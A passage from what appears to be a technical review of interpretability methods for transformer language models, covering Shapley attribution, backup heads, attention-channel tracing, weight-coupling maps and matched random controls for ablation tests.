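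The benchmark favours methods of this kind, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the main heads and looking for heads that responded. A score close to their original criterion does even better, at 97 percent, but the researcher must know which two names to compare. The new method also requires the researcher to supply the main heads in advance, so if that list is wrong, it will search for backups to the wrong heads.

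### Dividing the credit

Once two components interact, their separate effects no longer add up to the joint effect, so a researcher who wants one number per component needs a rule for splitting the interaction. The Shapley value, from game theory, does this by averaging over the orders in which one could restore the components. Let N be the set of n components under study and R(S) the readout when only those in a subset S are present. The credit of component i is

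φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [R(S with i added) − R(S)]

where the sum runs over all subsets S of N that leave out i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The toy model, with A and E left in place on a target prompt, needs four readouts:

| Present | Readout |
|---|---|
| Neither B nor C | 0 |
| B only | 2 |
| C only | 1.5 |
| Both | 2 |

B adds 2 if it is restored first and 0.5 if it is restored after C, for an average credit of 1.25. C adds 1.5 if it is restored first and nothing if it is restored after B, for an average credit of 0.75. The two credits sum to 2, the full joint effect.

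This average is the expected amount a component adds when the researcher restores the missing components in random order. C receives credit for what it could do in B's absence, although it writes nothing in the ordinary run. No single intervention produces an effect of 1.25. Removing B causes a drop of 0.5 if C can respond and 2 if C is absent or frozen, so a researcher predicting the effect of deleting B needs one of those two figures rather than the average.

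The credits also depend on which components the researcher includes. If B is the only candidate and C stays in place, B's credit is 0.5. The replacement values also affect the credits, just as they affect the result of a single ablation.

Exact calculation requires 2ⁿ readouts for each prompt, or about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. Sampling random orders makes the calculation feasible but adds random error, which shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders. Even with sampling, many of the subsets leave out most of the network, so the average includes readouts from models that may be too damaged to reveal much about how the intact one works.

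An approach that needs less computation is to ablate many random subsets and fit a linear equation that predicts the readout from which components are present. In the toy model, if all four combinations occur equally often, the fitted coefficients are 1.25 for B and 0.75 for C. These match the Shapley values because there are only two components. With more components, the two methods generally give different results. The equation's predictions are off by 0.375 for all four readouts because it has no term for the interaction between B and C.

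The coefficients also depend on the ablation rate. If the researcher removes each component in only a tenth of the runs, B's coefficient falls to 0.65 and C's to 0.15, because each is then usually present when the other is removed. A low rate gives coefficients close to the single effects and hides backups. Raising the rate reveals the backups but moves the model further from ordinary operation. Readers therefore need the ablation rate to interpret the coefficients fully.

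### When the responsible component is not unique

There is more than one defensible answer to which component is responsible for the toy model's readout on target prompts. B supplied the difference in the ordinary run, yet the model keeps most of it without B. McGrath and colleagues suggest that theories of actual causality could help here. These theories concern what caused an outcome in a particular case, including cases where something else would have produced it anyway. In one version, the investigator can hold other parts of the system at the values they actually had. With C held at zero, removing B lowers the readout by 2, so B is a cause and C is not. This result agrees with the direct effect in this example, and the method suits explaining a completed run. It is less useful for predicting what a deletion will do, because C will not stay at zero.

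Another approach is to ask which components are enough on their own. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, did this for a model with four parallel residual streams instead of the usual one. At a given layer they set two streams to zero, restored one of them, and measured how much of the resulting change in the model's predictions disappeared:

recovery = 1 − (change with one stream restored)/(change with both removed)

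Streams 0 and 2 were close substitutes, since restoring stream 0 alone recovered 81 percent and restoring stream 2 alone recovered 75 percent. Streams 1 and 3 were less evenly matched, at 67 and 82 percent respectively. The test applies equally well to two components that write to the same stream, but the result depends on how a component is restored. Peng and colleagues restored the values a stream had held in the ordinary run. C writes zero in that run, so their procedure would show no recovery, whereas letting C compute its own write would recover 75 percent.

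A component can pass a test of sufficiency and still appear unnecessary. In an informal experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B, the prompt listed four fruits and then counted off three of them, and the model had to supply the fourth. On the first prompt, the model preferred "Mango" to "Orange" by 9.35 logits. A second prompt changed one of the counted fruits, and the model preferred "Orange" by 10.72 logits. Copying the output of layer 12's attention from the first prompt into the second moved the logit difference 80 percent of the way back to its value on the first prompt. But setting the same output to zero on the first prompt left 93 percent of the preference for "Mango", which suggests that other components could produce the answer without it.

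On the second prompt, however, zeroing the layer removed almost the entire preference for "Orange", leaving a difference of 0.08 logits. Both prompts are well-formed questions with a correct answer, so the layer looks redundant for one answer and essential for the other. The gap between the two prompts shrank from about 20 logits to less than 9, so by that measure the layer is far from redundant. Zeroing may have both removed information and pushed the model towards "Mango", which would hide the loss on the first prompt. One pair of prompts is not enough to establish whether a true backup exists.

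Two heads in that layer also had a strong positive interaction. Copying either one alone recovered 17 percent of the gap, but copying both recovered 75 percent. A later component that needs both outputs would explain the result. The experimenter proposed instead that one head's output serves as input to the other, which is impossible for two heads in the same layer.

With larger groups, different selection criteria may produce different lists of candidates. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied Mamba-2, a language model that carries a compressed state from token to token instead of attending to all earlier tokens. Gates control how strongly each token writes to this state, and they respond unusually strongly at boundaries such as the start of a text or a line break, an effect Jiang and Zhang call the state sink. In a version with 2.7 billion parameters, they used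 two criteria to find the heads responsible. One picked 254 "specialists", whose gates responded to the start of a text but not to other boundaries. The other picked the 254 heads with the highest activation. Only 13 heads were in both sets.

They then zeroed the heads' outputs and measured how much more the model's loss rose, in nats (natural-log units), than when they removed the same number of random heads.

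| Heads removed | Number | Loss on the first eight tokens | Loss on line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All specialists | 254 | +1.70 | +6.79 |
| All high-activation heads | 254 | +2.40 | +7.34 |
| Heads in both sets | 13 | +1.26 | +3.40 |
| Specialists only | 241 | +0.82 | +6.58 |
| High-activation heads only | 241 | −0.16 | +1.68 |

A researcher who used either criterion alone could have reported a set of heads with a large effect as the circuit. For line breaks, both sets still had an effect without the 13 shared heads, so the overlap does not explain why both criteria worked. The evidence is weaker for the first eight tokens, where the high-activation heads had no detectable effect without the shared ones. In a 1.3-billion-parameter version, the pattern reversed, and only the high-activation heads kept a harmful effect without the overlap. Jiang and Zhang recommend this check, which takes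 two extra ablations, whenever heads are selected by a single criterion.

They tested interaction on a different pair of groups, the specialists and 1,810 "dual" heads whose gates respond to two types of boundary. On line breaks, removing the specialists raised the loss by 7.50 nats, and removing the dual heads lowered it by 0.87. Removing both raised it by 9.36, more than the 6.63 obtained by adding the separate effects. The dual heads therefore went from slightly harmful to helpful once the specialists were gone, as one would expect if dual heads can partly stand in for specialists. On the first eight tokens, however, the interaction had the opposite sign: removing both groups raised the loss by 4.16 nats, less than the sum of the separate effects, 4.81. Removing both groups also removed about 40 percent of the model's heads, so some of the extra loss on line breaks may come from the number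 of heads removed instead of the loss of a backup.

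## Finding which writers a given reader uses

A write affects the model's answer only through its readers, which are the later components and the output layer. Two writers in the same subspace can have different readers. In the toy model, A and B both write along u, but E responds only to A and C responds only to B, so a list of the writers along u doesn't show which one E depends on. Path patching can test this one connection at a time, but GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of attention heads in which the earlier head could feed the later one, before counting neurons. The reader's weights can narrow the search because they determine which directions it can respond to.

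### The directions an attention head reads

The simplest reader is a neuron without a gate. It takes the inner product of the stream x with a fixed vector r and applies a nonlinear function to the result. Since rᵀx is the sum of the terms rᵀcᵢ, where cᵢ is what writer i adds to the stream, each writer's contribution to the neuron's input is a single number when the normalisation scale is frozen.

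An attention head reads the stream at two positions at once. To decide how much the destination position i should take from the source position j, it computes a query W_Qᵀxᵢ and a key W_Kᵀxⱼ and takes their inner product:

score(i, j) = (W_Qᵀxᵢ)ᵀ(W_Kᵀxⱼ) = xᵢᵀMxⱼ, where M = W_QW_Kᵀ

This is a bilinear form, so it is linear in each stream vector when the other is fixed. The head divides its scores by a constant and applies softmax, which turns them into positive attention weights that sum to one. Some models also add biases or rotate the queries and keys to encode position, but the same form applies after a suitable adjustment to xᵢ and xⱼ.

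Both stream vectors are sums of writes, so the score is a sum over pairs of writes:

score(i, j) = Σₐ Σᵦ cₐ(i)ᵀMcᵦ(j)

Here cₐ(i) is what component a wrote at position i. To isolate one writer, let w be its write and x̄ the rest of the stream:

score(i, j) = x̄ᵢᵀMx̄ⱼ + x̄ᵢᵀMwⱼ + wᵢᵀMx̄ⱼ + wᵢᵀMwⱼ

The term x̄ᵢᵀMwⱼ is the writer's influence through the key, wᵢᵀMx̄ⱼ is its influence through the query, and wᵢᵀMwⱼ is nonzero only if it writes at both positions. The contribution of a write at one position therefore depends on the contents of the stream at the other.

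M has as many rows and columns as the stream has dimensions, 768 in GPT-2 Small, but its rank is at most the width of the head, which is 64. A singular value decomposition splits it into that many separate channels:

M = g₁q₁k₁ᵀ + g₂q₂k₂ᵀ + …

score(i, j) = Σₘ gₘ(qₘᵀxᵢ)(kₘᵀxⱼ)

The vectors qₘ are orthonormal, as are the vectors kₘ. For each channel, the head projects the destination onto qₘ and the source onto kₘ, then multiplies the two projections and the gain gₘ. A channel adds much to the score only if its gain and both projections are large enough, so the few channels that matter can vary between prompts.

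A two-dimensional example shows how a small write can carry the signal. Suppose a head has these two channels:

- q₁ = (0.6, 0.8), k₁ = (1, 0), with a gain of 5
- q₂ = (0.8, −0.6), k₂ = (0, 1), with a gain of 0.1

The reader can attend to source S, where the stream is (1, 1), or source T, where it is (0, 1). Two components have written to the stream at the destination.

| Write at the destination | Length | Added to the score for S | Added to the score for T |
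|---|---|---|---|
| (8, −6) | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | 10 | 0 |

The large write lies entirely along q₂, where the gain is low, and it raises both scores equally. The small write lies along q₁ and raises only the score for S. If the softmax acts on these scores directly, S receives 99.995 percent of the attention. Removing the large write doesn't change that figure, while removing the small one reduces it to 50 percent.

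A second head with q₁ and q₂ swapped would depend on the large write instead, even though both writes lie in the same plane. The large write would add 50 to the score for S and nothing to the score for T. The small write would add 0.2 to both scores.

### Why overlap is not enough

Both writes in the example fall inside the plane that the head reads, and most writes in a real model also overlap with most readers. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) reports that in GPT-2 Small, most earlier heads write something into the query or key subspace of each later head.

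Much of this overlap would occur even if the writes pointed in random directions. A 64-dimensional subspace has a twelfth of the dimensions of a 768-dimensional stream, so a random write has on average a twelfth of its squared length there, or about 29 percent of its length. A write would miss the subspace completely only if it were orthogonal to all 64 of its basis directions.

Finding more overlap between a writer and a reader than chance would produce also does little to identify the connections behind a particular behaviour, because training aligns so many writers and readers. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* estimates that 47 percent of the possible head-to-head connections in GPT-2 Small are significantly stronger than they would be if the heads' subspaces were randomly oriented, compared with about 2 percent in an untrained copy.

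Franco and Crovella compared two ways of scoring earlier heads for two readers, which are among the heads that copy the correct name in the repeated-name task. When they used all of a reader's channels, many heads scored highly, and the ones that Wang and colleagues had identified as relevant did not stand out. When they used only the channels that accounted for the reader's score on the prompt, one of the relevant heads, L8H6, stood out for both readers.

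### Coupling measured from the weights

The cheapest approach needs no prompts at all. Elhage and colleagues introduced a score for how well one head's output matrix lines up with another head's input. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* extends it to neurons, the embeddings and the output layer. If W is the writer's matrix and R the reader's, their coupling is

C = ‖RW‖/(‖R‖‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. R is M for influence through the key, Mᵀ for influence through the query, and the reader's combined value and output matrix for influence through what it copies. C² is a weighted average of the squared cosines between the directions the writer can use and those the reader responds to, with more weight on the directions where each has a higher gain. For two neurons, C is simply the absolute cosine between one's write vector and the other's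 read vector. With random orientations, C² averages exactly 1/d.

In the example, a neuron writing along the line of the large write would have a query coupling of 0.02, while one writing along the line of the small write would have a coupling just under 1. But C does not depend on what either component does on a given prompt, so a neuron with a coupling of 1 may never fire, or the sources may have nothing along the matching key direction. The paper therefore describes its map as showing potential connections, not actual traffic.

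To select connections, the paper compares each head pair with others of the same type that are the same number of layers apart. In GPT-2 Small, this keeps 1,051 of 28,512 candidates, counting the query, key and value routes separately. Computing the whole map takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B on one consumer graphics card.

Clustering the selected connections produced one cluster of 30 heads that contained all five of the model's known induction heads. The main causal test measured this cluster's effect on induction gain, which is how much lower the model's loss is on the second copy of a block of random tokens than on the first. Replacing the 30 heads' outputs with their averages removed 94.7 percent of the gain, compared with a median of 1.9 percent for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Removing the five induction heads alone eliminated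 60.8 percent.

This is good evidence that the clustering found heads involved in induction, but it does not test the connections between them, because the ablation removes each head's output from every reader. For example, L4H11 has the strongest key coupling to each of the five induction heads, yet ablating it alone removed only 1.9 percent of the gain.

### Neurons that write into induction heads

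*The Communication Map of a Transformer* also tests whether coupling can identify the neurons that feed the induction heads. It scores each neuron in an earlier layer by adding up its squared couplings to the five heads through their queries, keys and values. It then replaces the activations of the highest-ranked neurons with their averages and measures how much induction gain is lost. Each ablation has five control sets of random neurons, with the same number from each layer.

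The table gives the percentage of the gain removed. For the random sets, it gives the median, with the highest of the five in brackets.

| Neurons ablated | GPT-2 Small, selected | GPT-2 Small, random | Pythia-160M, selected | Pythia-160M, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.0 (0.2) | 0.2 | 0.3 (1.5) |
| 300 | 3.4 | 0.1 (2.0) | 4.2 | 0.9 (17.9) |
| 1,000 | 19.5 | 0.1 (0.9) | 37.1 | 5.1 (9.2) |

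In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top 1,000 neurons (2.7 percent of the total) removed over 20 times as much of the gain as ablating the most damaging random set. Many of the strongest writers are in layer 4, but this cannot explain the difference because the random sets have the same number of neurons in that layer. No small group was critical, so the neurons' support for induction appears to be spread over hundreds of them.

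The matching did not account for how active the neurons are or how large their writes are. If the selected neurons are unusually active, removing them would disturb the model more, regardless of where they write. This is a bigger concern for Pythia-160M, where removing the top 1,000 raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.42 nats, about 16 times as much as removing random neurons, than for GPT-2 Small, where the rise was 0.11 nats, about twice that for random neurons. In Pythia-160M, removing one random set of 300 neurons also reduced the gain far more than removing the selected 300. Even in GPT-2, the test supports the ranking of writers but does not show that their effect runs through the induction heads, because the ablation changes what all later components receive, including any that support induction in other ways. Patching only the paths from these neurons to the induction heads would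 test this.

### Tracing signals on a single prompt

Franco and Crovella combine a reader's weights with the activations from one prompt. They looked at cases where a head gives more than half its attention to one source token, excluding the first token, which heads often attend to when they have nothing to do. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Split the head's score for that source into its 64 channels.
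2. Discard as many channels as possible whose contributions together sum to zero or less. Those that remain all have positive contributions. There are usually 20 or fewer, and often just two or three.
3. Measure how much every earlier head wrote along the remaining directions, weighting each by the square root of its gain.
4. Keep the smallest set of heads that supplies 70 percent of the total, then repeat the procedure for each of these heads.

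The singular value decompositions depend only on the weights. After computing them, the method needs one run of the model per prompt and no contrast prompts. The channels a head uses often suit its function. L4H11, which attends to the previous token, mainly used one channel, while a head that detects identical tokens used many.

To test a connection, Franco and Crovella subtracted the earlier head's signal, either from the whole stream or only from the reader's input. With few exceptions, this weakened the preference for the correct name, and adding a second copy of the signal strengthened it. The edits were small, and those restricted to one reader typically changed the length of its input by less than 1 percent. For comparison, the researchers removed the same number of the reader's unused channels, chosen at random. This matches the number of channels removed but not the size of the signal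 removed, which could well be larger for the selected channels.

The traced heads only partly match the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by patching. After further filtering, 52 percent of the traced heads were in that circuit, and the trace included 69 percent of the circuit's heads. Some of the extra heads may be real contributors, but the two-dimensional example shows how the method can also include spurious ones. In that example, both channels contribute positively to the score for S, so the method discards neither. Step 3 then assigns 59 percent of the total to the small write and 41 percent to the large write. The 70 percent rule keeps both, although the large write has no effect on attention.

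A later method, ACC++, addresses this problem by measuring the attention weight itself. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, treat each pairing of a component's write with a channel as a candidate. The writers can be MLPs and token embeddings as well as heads. The researchers rank the candidates with integrated gradients, a method that averages an output's slope over steps between a baseline input and the actual one. They then remove candidates from the top of the ranking, recalculating the attention weights each time, until the attention on the chosen source drops below a threshold. They do this separately for the destination and for the sources, and recursively for each earlier head they find.

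In the example, ACC++ would rank the small write first because only that write favours S over T. It also handles some redundancy that single ablations miss, because it keeps removing writes until the attention falls.

ACC++ also needs just one run per prompt. On the repeated-name task, its traces averaged 154 connections in GPT-2 Small and 215 in Gemma-2-2B, down from 639 and 7,086 with an earlier version, ACC. Most signals used only one channel. The traces also showed that a head can use different signals for the same job. In GPT-2 Small, the name-copying head L9H9 received markedly different signals depending on which name came first in the prompt.

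The causal criterion concerns only one head's attention weight. Removing the selected signals lowers that weight by construction, but the model's answer may not depend on that head. Franco and colleagues separately ablated some of the signals and found that this often had a measurable effect on the repeated-name task. A component missing from the trace may still contribute, because the search stops at the threshold. ACC++ also does not trace what caused an MLP to write its signal, and it cannot find a dormant backup like C.

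### Passing credit backwards

Unpack, the method in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, traces credit from the answer back to the input. It first gives each component credit equal to its direct logit attribution. It divides a head's credit among the source positions according to their attention weights and, in the best-performing version, how far each source's value points in the direction of the head's output. It then divides each position's share among the earlier components that wrote there, according to their contributions to the key, and follows the query and value in a similar way. For an MLP, it divides the credit among the neurons and then among the writes that activated them. It stops when all the credit has reached the token embeddings or has become too small to follow.

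Following a head's queries and values as well as its keys makes a large difference. On 100 repeated-name prompts in GPT-2 Small, three versions that followed only the keys gave the correct name the most credit of any token on 1, 2 and 21 percent of prompts. The corresponding versions that followed all three inputs did so on 51, 64 and 97 percent.

High credit for the correct name could simply reflect copying, so the paper also traced the credit for predicting the repeated name. The repeated name's first occurrence received 22.2 percent of the positive credit and its second received 7.3 percent. In similar prompts without a repeated name, the name in the second position received 23.9 percent when it was the target. These results are consistent with the known circuit, in which the second occurrence triggers suppression of the repeated name.

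Unpack can also start from a chosen reader. It recovered three known connections in GPT-2 Small, finding the expected type of earlier head among the top 100 contributors in at least 95 percent of cases. But the researchers had to specify whether to look at queries, keys or values, because early heads and MLPs can get a high total from many weak paths.

The method needs one forward pass and no gradients, but the number of scores grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of paths grows much faster. The paper reports that knockout experiments support its component-level scores. The division of credit is partly a convention, since queries, keys and values each receive a third regardless of their effect. The paper acknowledges that the result describes one run and does not measure what would happen if a write changed.

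### Direct gradients between smaller parts

A whole attention head may not be the right unit for a reader. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits each weight matrix into a sum of simpler matrices UVᵀ, called subcomponents, each of which reads along one vector V and writes along another, U. The method optimises the subcomponents so that they add up to the original weights and only a few are needed on any input. The model's output should change little when the others are removed, even in the combinations chosen to change it most.

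In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, attention subcomponents typically spanned several heads. For example, one query subcomponent responds to some linking verbs, such as "is", and works with a key subcomponent to detect such a verb used with "it". Looking for a single head that reads this signal could miss part of the computation.

Because an ordinary gradient mixes direct and indirect effects, the paper connects subcomponents using gradients that follow only the direct path through the stream. In the simplest case, where the writer adds straight to the stream and the reader takes its input straight from it, the contribution to the reader's activation is

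(V_readerᵀU_writer) × (the writer's activation)/σ

with the scale σ frozen and the normalisation's other weights absorbed into V_reader. The inner product shows how well the writer's and reader's directions match, and the activation shows how strongly the writer used its direction on this input.

The gradients take little compute once the subcomponents exist, but each model needs its own decomposition, and training one is a substantial optimisation problem. The causal evidence comes from ablating subcomponents and from an experiment in which editing some by hand changed the model's predictions about emotions as the researchers intended. This evidence supports the choice of subcomponents more directly than it supports any single connection between them.

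### What frozen attention patterns leave out

Some attribution methods also hold the attention weights fixed at their values from the ordinary run. With Aᵢⱼ as the weight on source j, the head's output becomes

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_Vᵀxⱼ

which is linear in the earlier writes, apart from normalisation. This makes it easy to divide up what the head copied, but it omits the effect of any write that determined where the head looked.

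In the repeated-name circuit, the heads that suppress the repeated name act on the name-copying heads through their queries, and previous-token heads act on induction heads through their keys. Freezing attention removes both effects. *Every Component Is a Lookup* makes a related criticism of information flow routes, an earlier tracing method that follows only the values.

Running an ablation twice, once with attention frozen and once with it recomputed, can separate the two kinds of effect. Suppose the head in the two-dimensional example copies a value of 1 from S and 0 from T, and normally outputs almost exactly 1. Removing the small write from the destination doesn't change the output if the attention weights are frozen, but lowers it to 0.5 if they are recomputed. The small write therefore affects this head's output only by changing where the head attends.

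## Controls that match the component

Ablating almost any group of components does some damage, so the amount of damage means little on its own. In the Pythia-160M test of neurons coupled to induction heads, for example, one random set of 300 neurons did more damage than the selected 300. Testing whether removing the chosen components does more damage than removing comparable ones requires a null distribution, which is the spread of effects over many matched control sets.

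### Drawing the control sets

The test has five steps:

1. Split the prompts into two halves, keeping closely related prompts in the same half.
2. Choose the candidate components using only the first half. Fix the type of ablation and the readout before looking at the second half.
3. Draw many control sets of the same size. For each candidate, pick at random a component of the same kind in the same layer and, where possible, with a write of similar length. Leave the candidates out of the pool.
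4. On the second half, ablate the candidates and each control set in the same way, and record the effects.
5. Count how many control sets have an effect at least as large as the candidates'.

Without the split, a set of useless components can easily pass. Suppose 300 heads have no real effect, but noise gives each measured effect a standard deviation of 0.1. The eight heads with the largest measured effects will average about 0.23, or 1.85 in total if the effects add up. The total for eight randomly chosen heads has a standard deviation of only 0.28, so the selected set would be more than six standard deviations above the null. On new prompts with independent noise, the selected set's expected effect is zero, like any other set's.

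A positive estimate can also fail to replicate on new data even when no one has searched for the best components. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied whether models that follow a misleading cue use information about that cue when they explain their answers. The study assigned each question to a development, selection or test split and fixed the design before opening the test split. On the selection split, one edit to Llama-3.2-1B's activations had an estimated 0.18 percent of the effect of changing the cue itself, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.35 percent. On the test split, the estimate was −0.06 percent and the interval included zero.

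Excluding the candidates from the control pool stops them from raising the null. Without exclusion, a random set of eight heads from a model with 336 would contain at least one of eight candidates 18 percent of the time. But exclusion also shrinks the pool. If the model has 12 heads per layer and three candidates share a layer, only 84 control trios remain in that layer. If seven of the 12 are candidates, only five heads remain, too few for a matched set, and the researcher has to take some controls from neighbouring layers.

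### The p-value

If k of n control sets match or exceed the candidates' effect, the p-value is

p = (k + 1)/(n + 1)

If the candidates were no different from the controls, they would be one more draw from the same pool. Each of the n + 1 sets would then be equally likely to occupy any place in the ranking, so the chance that the candidates ranked in the top k + 1 would be (k + 1)/(n + 1). Using k/n instead would give p = 0 whenever no control reached the candidates' effect, which no finite number of draws can justify.

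Under this formula, the number of draws also limits how small p can be, however large the candidates' effect is. The smallest possible p is about 0.17 with five draws, 0.048 (1/21) with 20, and 0.0099 with 100. A researcher who tests ten groups of components and divides the usual 0.05 threshold by ten needs p to be at most 0.005, which requires at least 199 draws for each group.

More draws also make the estimate of p more precise. If the true value is 0.05, the standard error is about 0.02 with 100 draws and 0.007 with 1,000. These standard errors don't include variation between prompts, because the draws vary only the components. Resampling the prompts gives a separate confidence interval for the effect itself.

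The formula applies only if the controls are random draws. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of control in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied how Llama-3-70B completes patterns of arbitrary words that follow the rule ABA or ABB. They scored its heads by patching on 20 prompts, then ablated the heads in order of score on 20 other prompts. In the control condition, they instead ablated the lowest-scoring head from the same layer as each of these heads. The probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero in the main condition, but in the control condition it reached zero only after they had ablated almost every head in the model.

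This design uses separate prompts for selection and testing, and it rules out the heads' layers as an explanation. But a layer's lowest-scoring head is probably one of its least important, so it is a weaker comparison than a typical head. The experiment shows that the ranking separates the top heads from the bottom ones. Repeated random draws of heads from the same layers would show how much the top heads differ from typical ones.

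### What each match rules out

Matching the controls to the candidate components on a given property rules out one alternative explanation for a large effect. Matching on the number of components rules out the simplest explanation, which is that the candidates did more damage because there were more of them.

Matching on layer matters because an early component feeds many later ones. In Nadaf's reward model, for example, patching the first two MLPs had by far the largest effects. A component in a layer after the point of measurement cannot have any effect. Without layer matching, early candidates might exceed the null and late ones fall short of it just because of their position. Li and colleagues guarded against this by drawing their random heads from the same layers as the candidates.

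Matching on kind prevents a comparison between a whole MLP layer and a single attention head, which may write much less.

Matching on length controls for the size of the disturbance. Removing a long write moves the stream further from its usual state than removing a short one, and can change the scale σ, whatever the write represents. The length to match is that of the change the ablation makes, ‖cᵢ′ − cᵢ‖. For component A, this is 6 under zero ablation and 0 under mean ablation.

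Components may still differ in how much the model depends on them to produce fluent text. Eftekharizadeh argues that controls should match the candidates on this dependence as well as on layer and kind. One possible measure is how much ablating a component raises the loss on ordinary text. Matching on this would have helped with the neurons coupled to Pythia-160M's induction heads, because removing those neurons also did unusual damage on ordinary text.

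Even well-matched controls can lead to the wrong conclusion if the readout does not fit the claim. Suppose the toy model has 20 more components, each writing a constant 2 along u, and the offset rises by 40 to keep R at 2 on target prompts and 0 on contrast prompts. On target prompts, each new component writes exactly as much as B.

| Component set to zero | Fall in R on target prompts | Fall in the difference between target and contrast prompts |
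|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any one of the 20 | 2 | 0 |

When the readout is R on target prompts, all 20 controls have a larger effect than B, so p = 21/21 = 1. When the readout is the difference between the two types of prompt, none of the controls has a larger effect, so p = 1/21, the lowest value possible with 20 draws. The first result correctly indicates that the model's answer on target prompts depends less on B than on any of the controls, but it is irrelevant to the claim that B distinguishes the two types of prompt.

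### Matching too closely

Some matches remove the effect that the test is supposed to detect. Suppose the researcher requires each control's write to change by 2 between contrast and target prompts, as B's does. Only components that carry the prompt type qualify. Removing a control that has no backup would lower the difference by 2, compared with 0.5 for B. B would then fail the test even though it affects the readout.

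The problem is clearest for direct effects, where controls that match the candidate on wᵀ(cᵢ′ − cᵢ) have the same direct effect as the candidate by definition. The candidate acts on the readout through this quantity, so holding it constant removes the difference the comparison is meant to measure. Matching on the size of the write within the shared subspace causes a similar problem, because a large write there may be how the mechanism works.

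Matching on the length of the whole write is safer but can still hide part of an effect. A head that performs a task may write more on prompts that require the task, so matching on those prompts selects controls that are also unusually active. Measuring length on ordinary text avoids this, but then the candidate may cause a larger disturbance than its controls on the task prompts. Matching on generic importance has the same problem for induction heads. They help predict ordinary text, so their controls would be other heads that the model relies on heavily.

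Matching controls by layer can also raise the null if the control pool includes parts of the mechanism that the selection missed. A candidate that fails a strict test may therefore be a real cause that is no more important than the components most like it. Repeating the test while adding one matching criterion at a time shows which criterion changes the result.

### Large writers that fail the test

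*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* tested components with large writes against random sets of components. The paper examines whether a model follows its prompt or its memory when the two conflict. To find a direction for this choice in Qwen2.5-1.5B, it took the average residual stream at the final position of layer 21 (of 28) on items where the model followed the prompt, and subtracted the average on items where the model followed its memory.

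They then chose the eight heads that wrote most along this direction and the eight whose individual removal most affected the answer. The table shows how much the signal along the direction fell when they removed each set.

| Heads removed | Fall in the signal | Comparison with 100 random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Eight largest writers | 0.174 | p = 0.36 |
| Eight heads chosen by ablation | 0.638 | larger than all 100 |
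| Random sets of eight | 0.141 on average | standard deviation 0.108 |

About 35 of the 100 random sets lowered the signal at least as much as the largest writers did. Mean ablation gave the same result, so using zero as the replacement value does not explain it. The heads chosen by ablation lowered the signal more than every random set did (p = 1/101, or 0.0099). They were selected with a different readout, the difference between the answers' logits, so this test is less circular than one that reuses the selection readout.

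A single random set is not enough, according to the paper, because the effects of random sets vary too much. A set one standard deviation below the average effect would have lowered the signal by 0.033, making the writers look five times as effective as chance, while one a standard deviation above the average would have lowered it by 0.249, more than the writers did.

The two selected sets had no heads in common, but two random sets of eight heads out of 336 would also have none in common 82 percent of the time. The lack of overlap is therefore weak evidence against the writers. It means only that ranking by projection was no better than chance at finding the heads chosen by ablation.

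The heads identified as writers also changed with the layer where the researchers read the signal. They came from layers 19 to 21 when the readout was at layer 21, and from layers 10 to 15 when it was at layer 15. Some change was unavoidable, because heads after layer 15 cannot contribute to the stream there. But heads in layers 10 to 15 were also eligible for the layer 21 readout and none made the list, so the ranking favoured heads close to the point of measurement. This is possibly because a direction estimated from the stream at some layer partly consists of the latest writes, as in Vicidomini's work on truth.

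The test's main weakness is that, as described, it matches random sets only on the number of heads. About a fifth of the model's heads come after layer 21 and cannot change a signal read there, while some early heads may disrupt it a great deal. Matching on layer could therefore raise or lower the null. The heads chosen by ablation would probably still pass, because their effect is 4.6 standard deviations above that of the average random set. The verdict on the writers is less secure, because the fairest comparison would be with other heads from layers 19 to 21, which might have smaller effects than sets drawn from the whole model.

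### Heads that matter for one task

A random set is also a poor match for heads that the model depends on heavily for many tasks. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* therefore used the same ablation procedure to find the eight most important heads for a second task, recalling a memorised fact. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference on each task.

| Heads removed | Following a contradictory prompt | Recalling a fact |
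|---|---|---|
| Eight chosen on contradictory prompts | 6.76 | 0.35 |
| Eight chosen on recall | 1.90 | 6.79 |

Removing the first set reversed the model's preference on 84.3 percent of contradictory prompts but on only 0.8 percent of recall prompts. Removing each set did about the same damage to its own task, so the recall heads serve as a control of similar importance. On contradictory prompts, removing the recall heads did less than a third as much damage as removing the first set. This is good evidence that the first set does something more specific than keeping the model working, although the comparison uses one control set rather than a distribution of them.

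The paper also compared the important heads before and after several kinds of further training, and found that seven or eight of the original eight remained in the top eight. For overlaps like this, an exact calculation can replace random draws. If every set of eight out of 336 heads were equally likely, the probability of sharing at least seven would be about 7 × 10⁻¹³. But some heads may be more likely than others to be important. If a few heads mattered for almost everything, they would appear on both lists even if training had changed the mechanism. That explanation is less likely because none of the recall heads are among the original eight.

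### Heads whose output contains the answer

Heads can also carry task information without having much effect on the answer. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that vision-language models use to find the right image among several. A typical question is "In the image that contains a sofa, is there a bottle?" They ranked the 1,152 heads in each of the four main models twice, once by how reliably a head's attention picked out the right image and once by how well a small trained network could use the head's output to identify that image among 1,200 candidates.

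Park and colleagues call the top heads in the second ranking "writer heads", but the ranking measures whether a head's output contains recoverable information, not how much the head writes along a particular direction. The top-100 lists for the two measures shared 35 to 47 heads, compared with about nine for two unrelated rankings.

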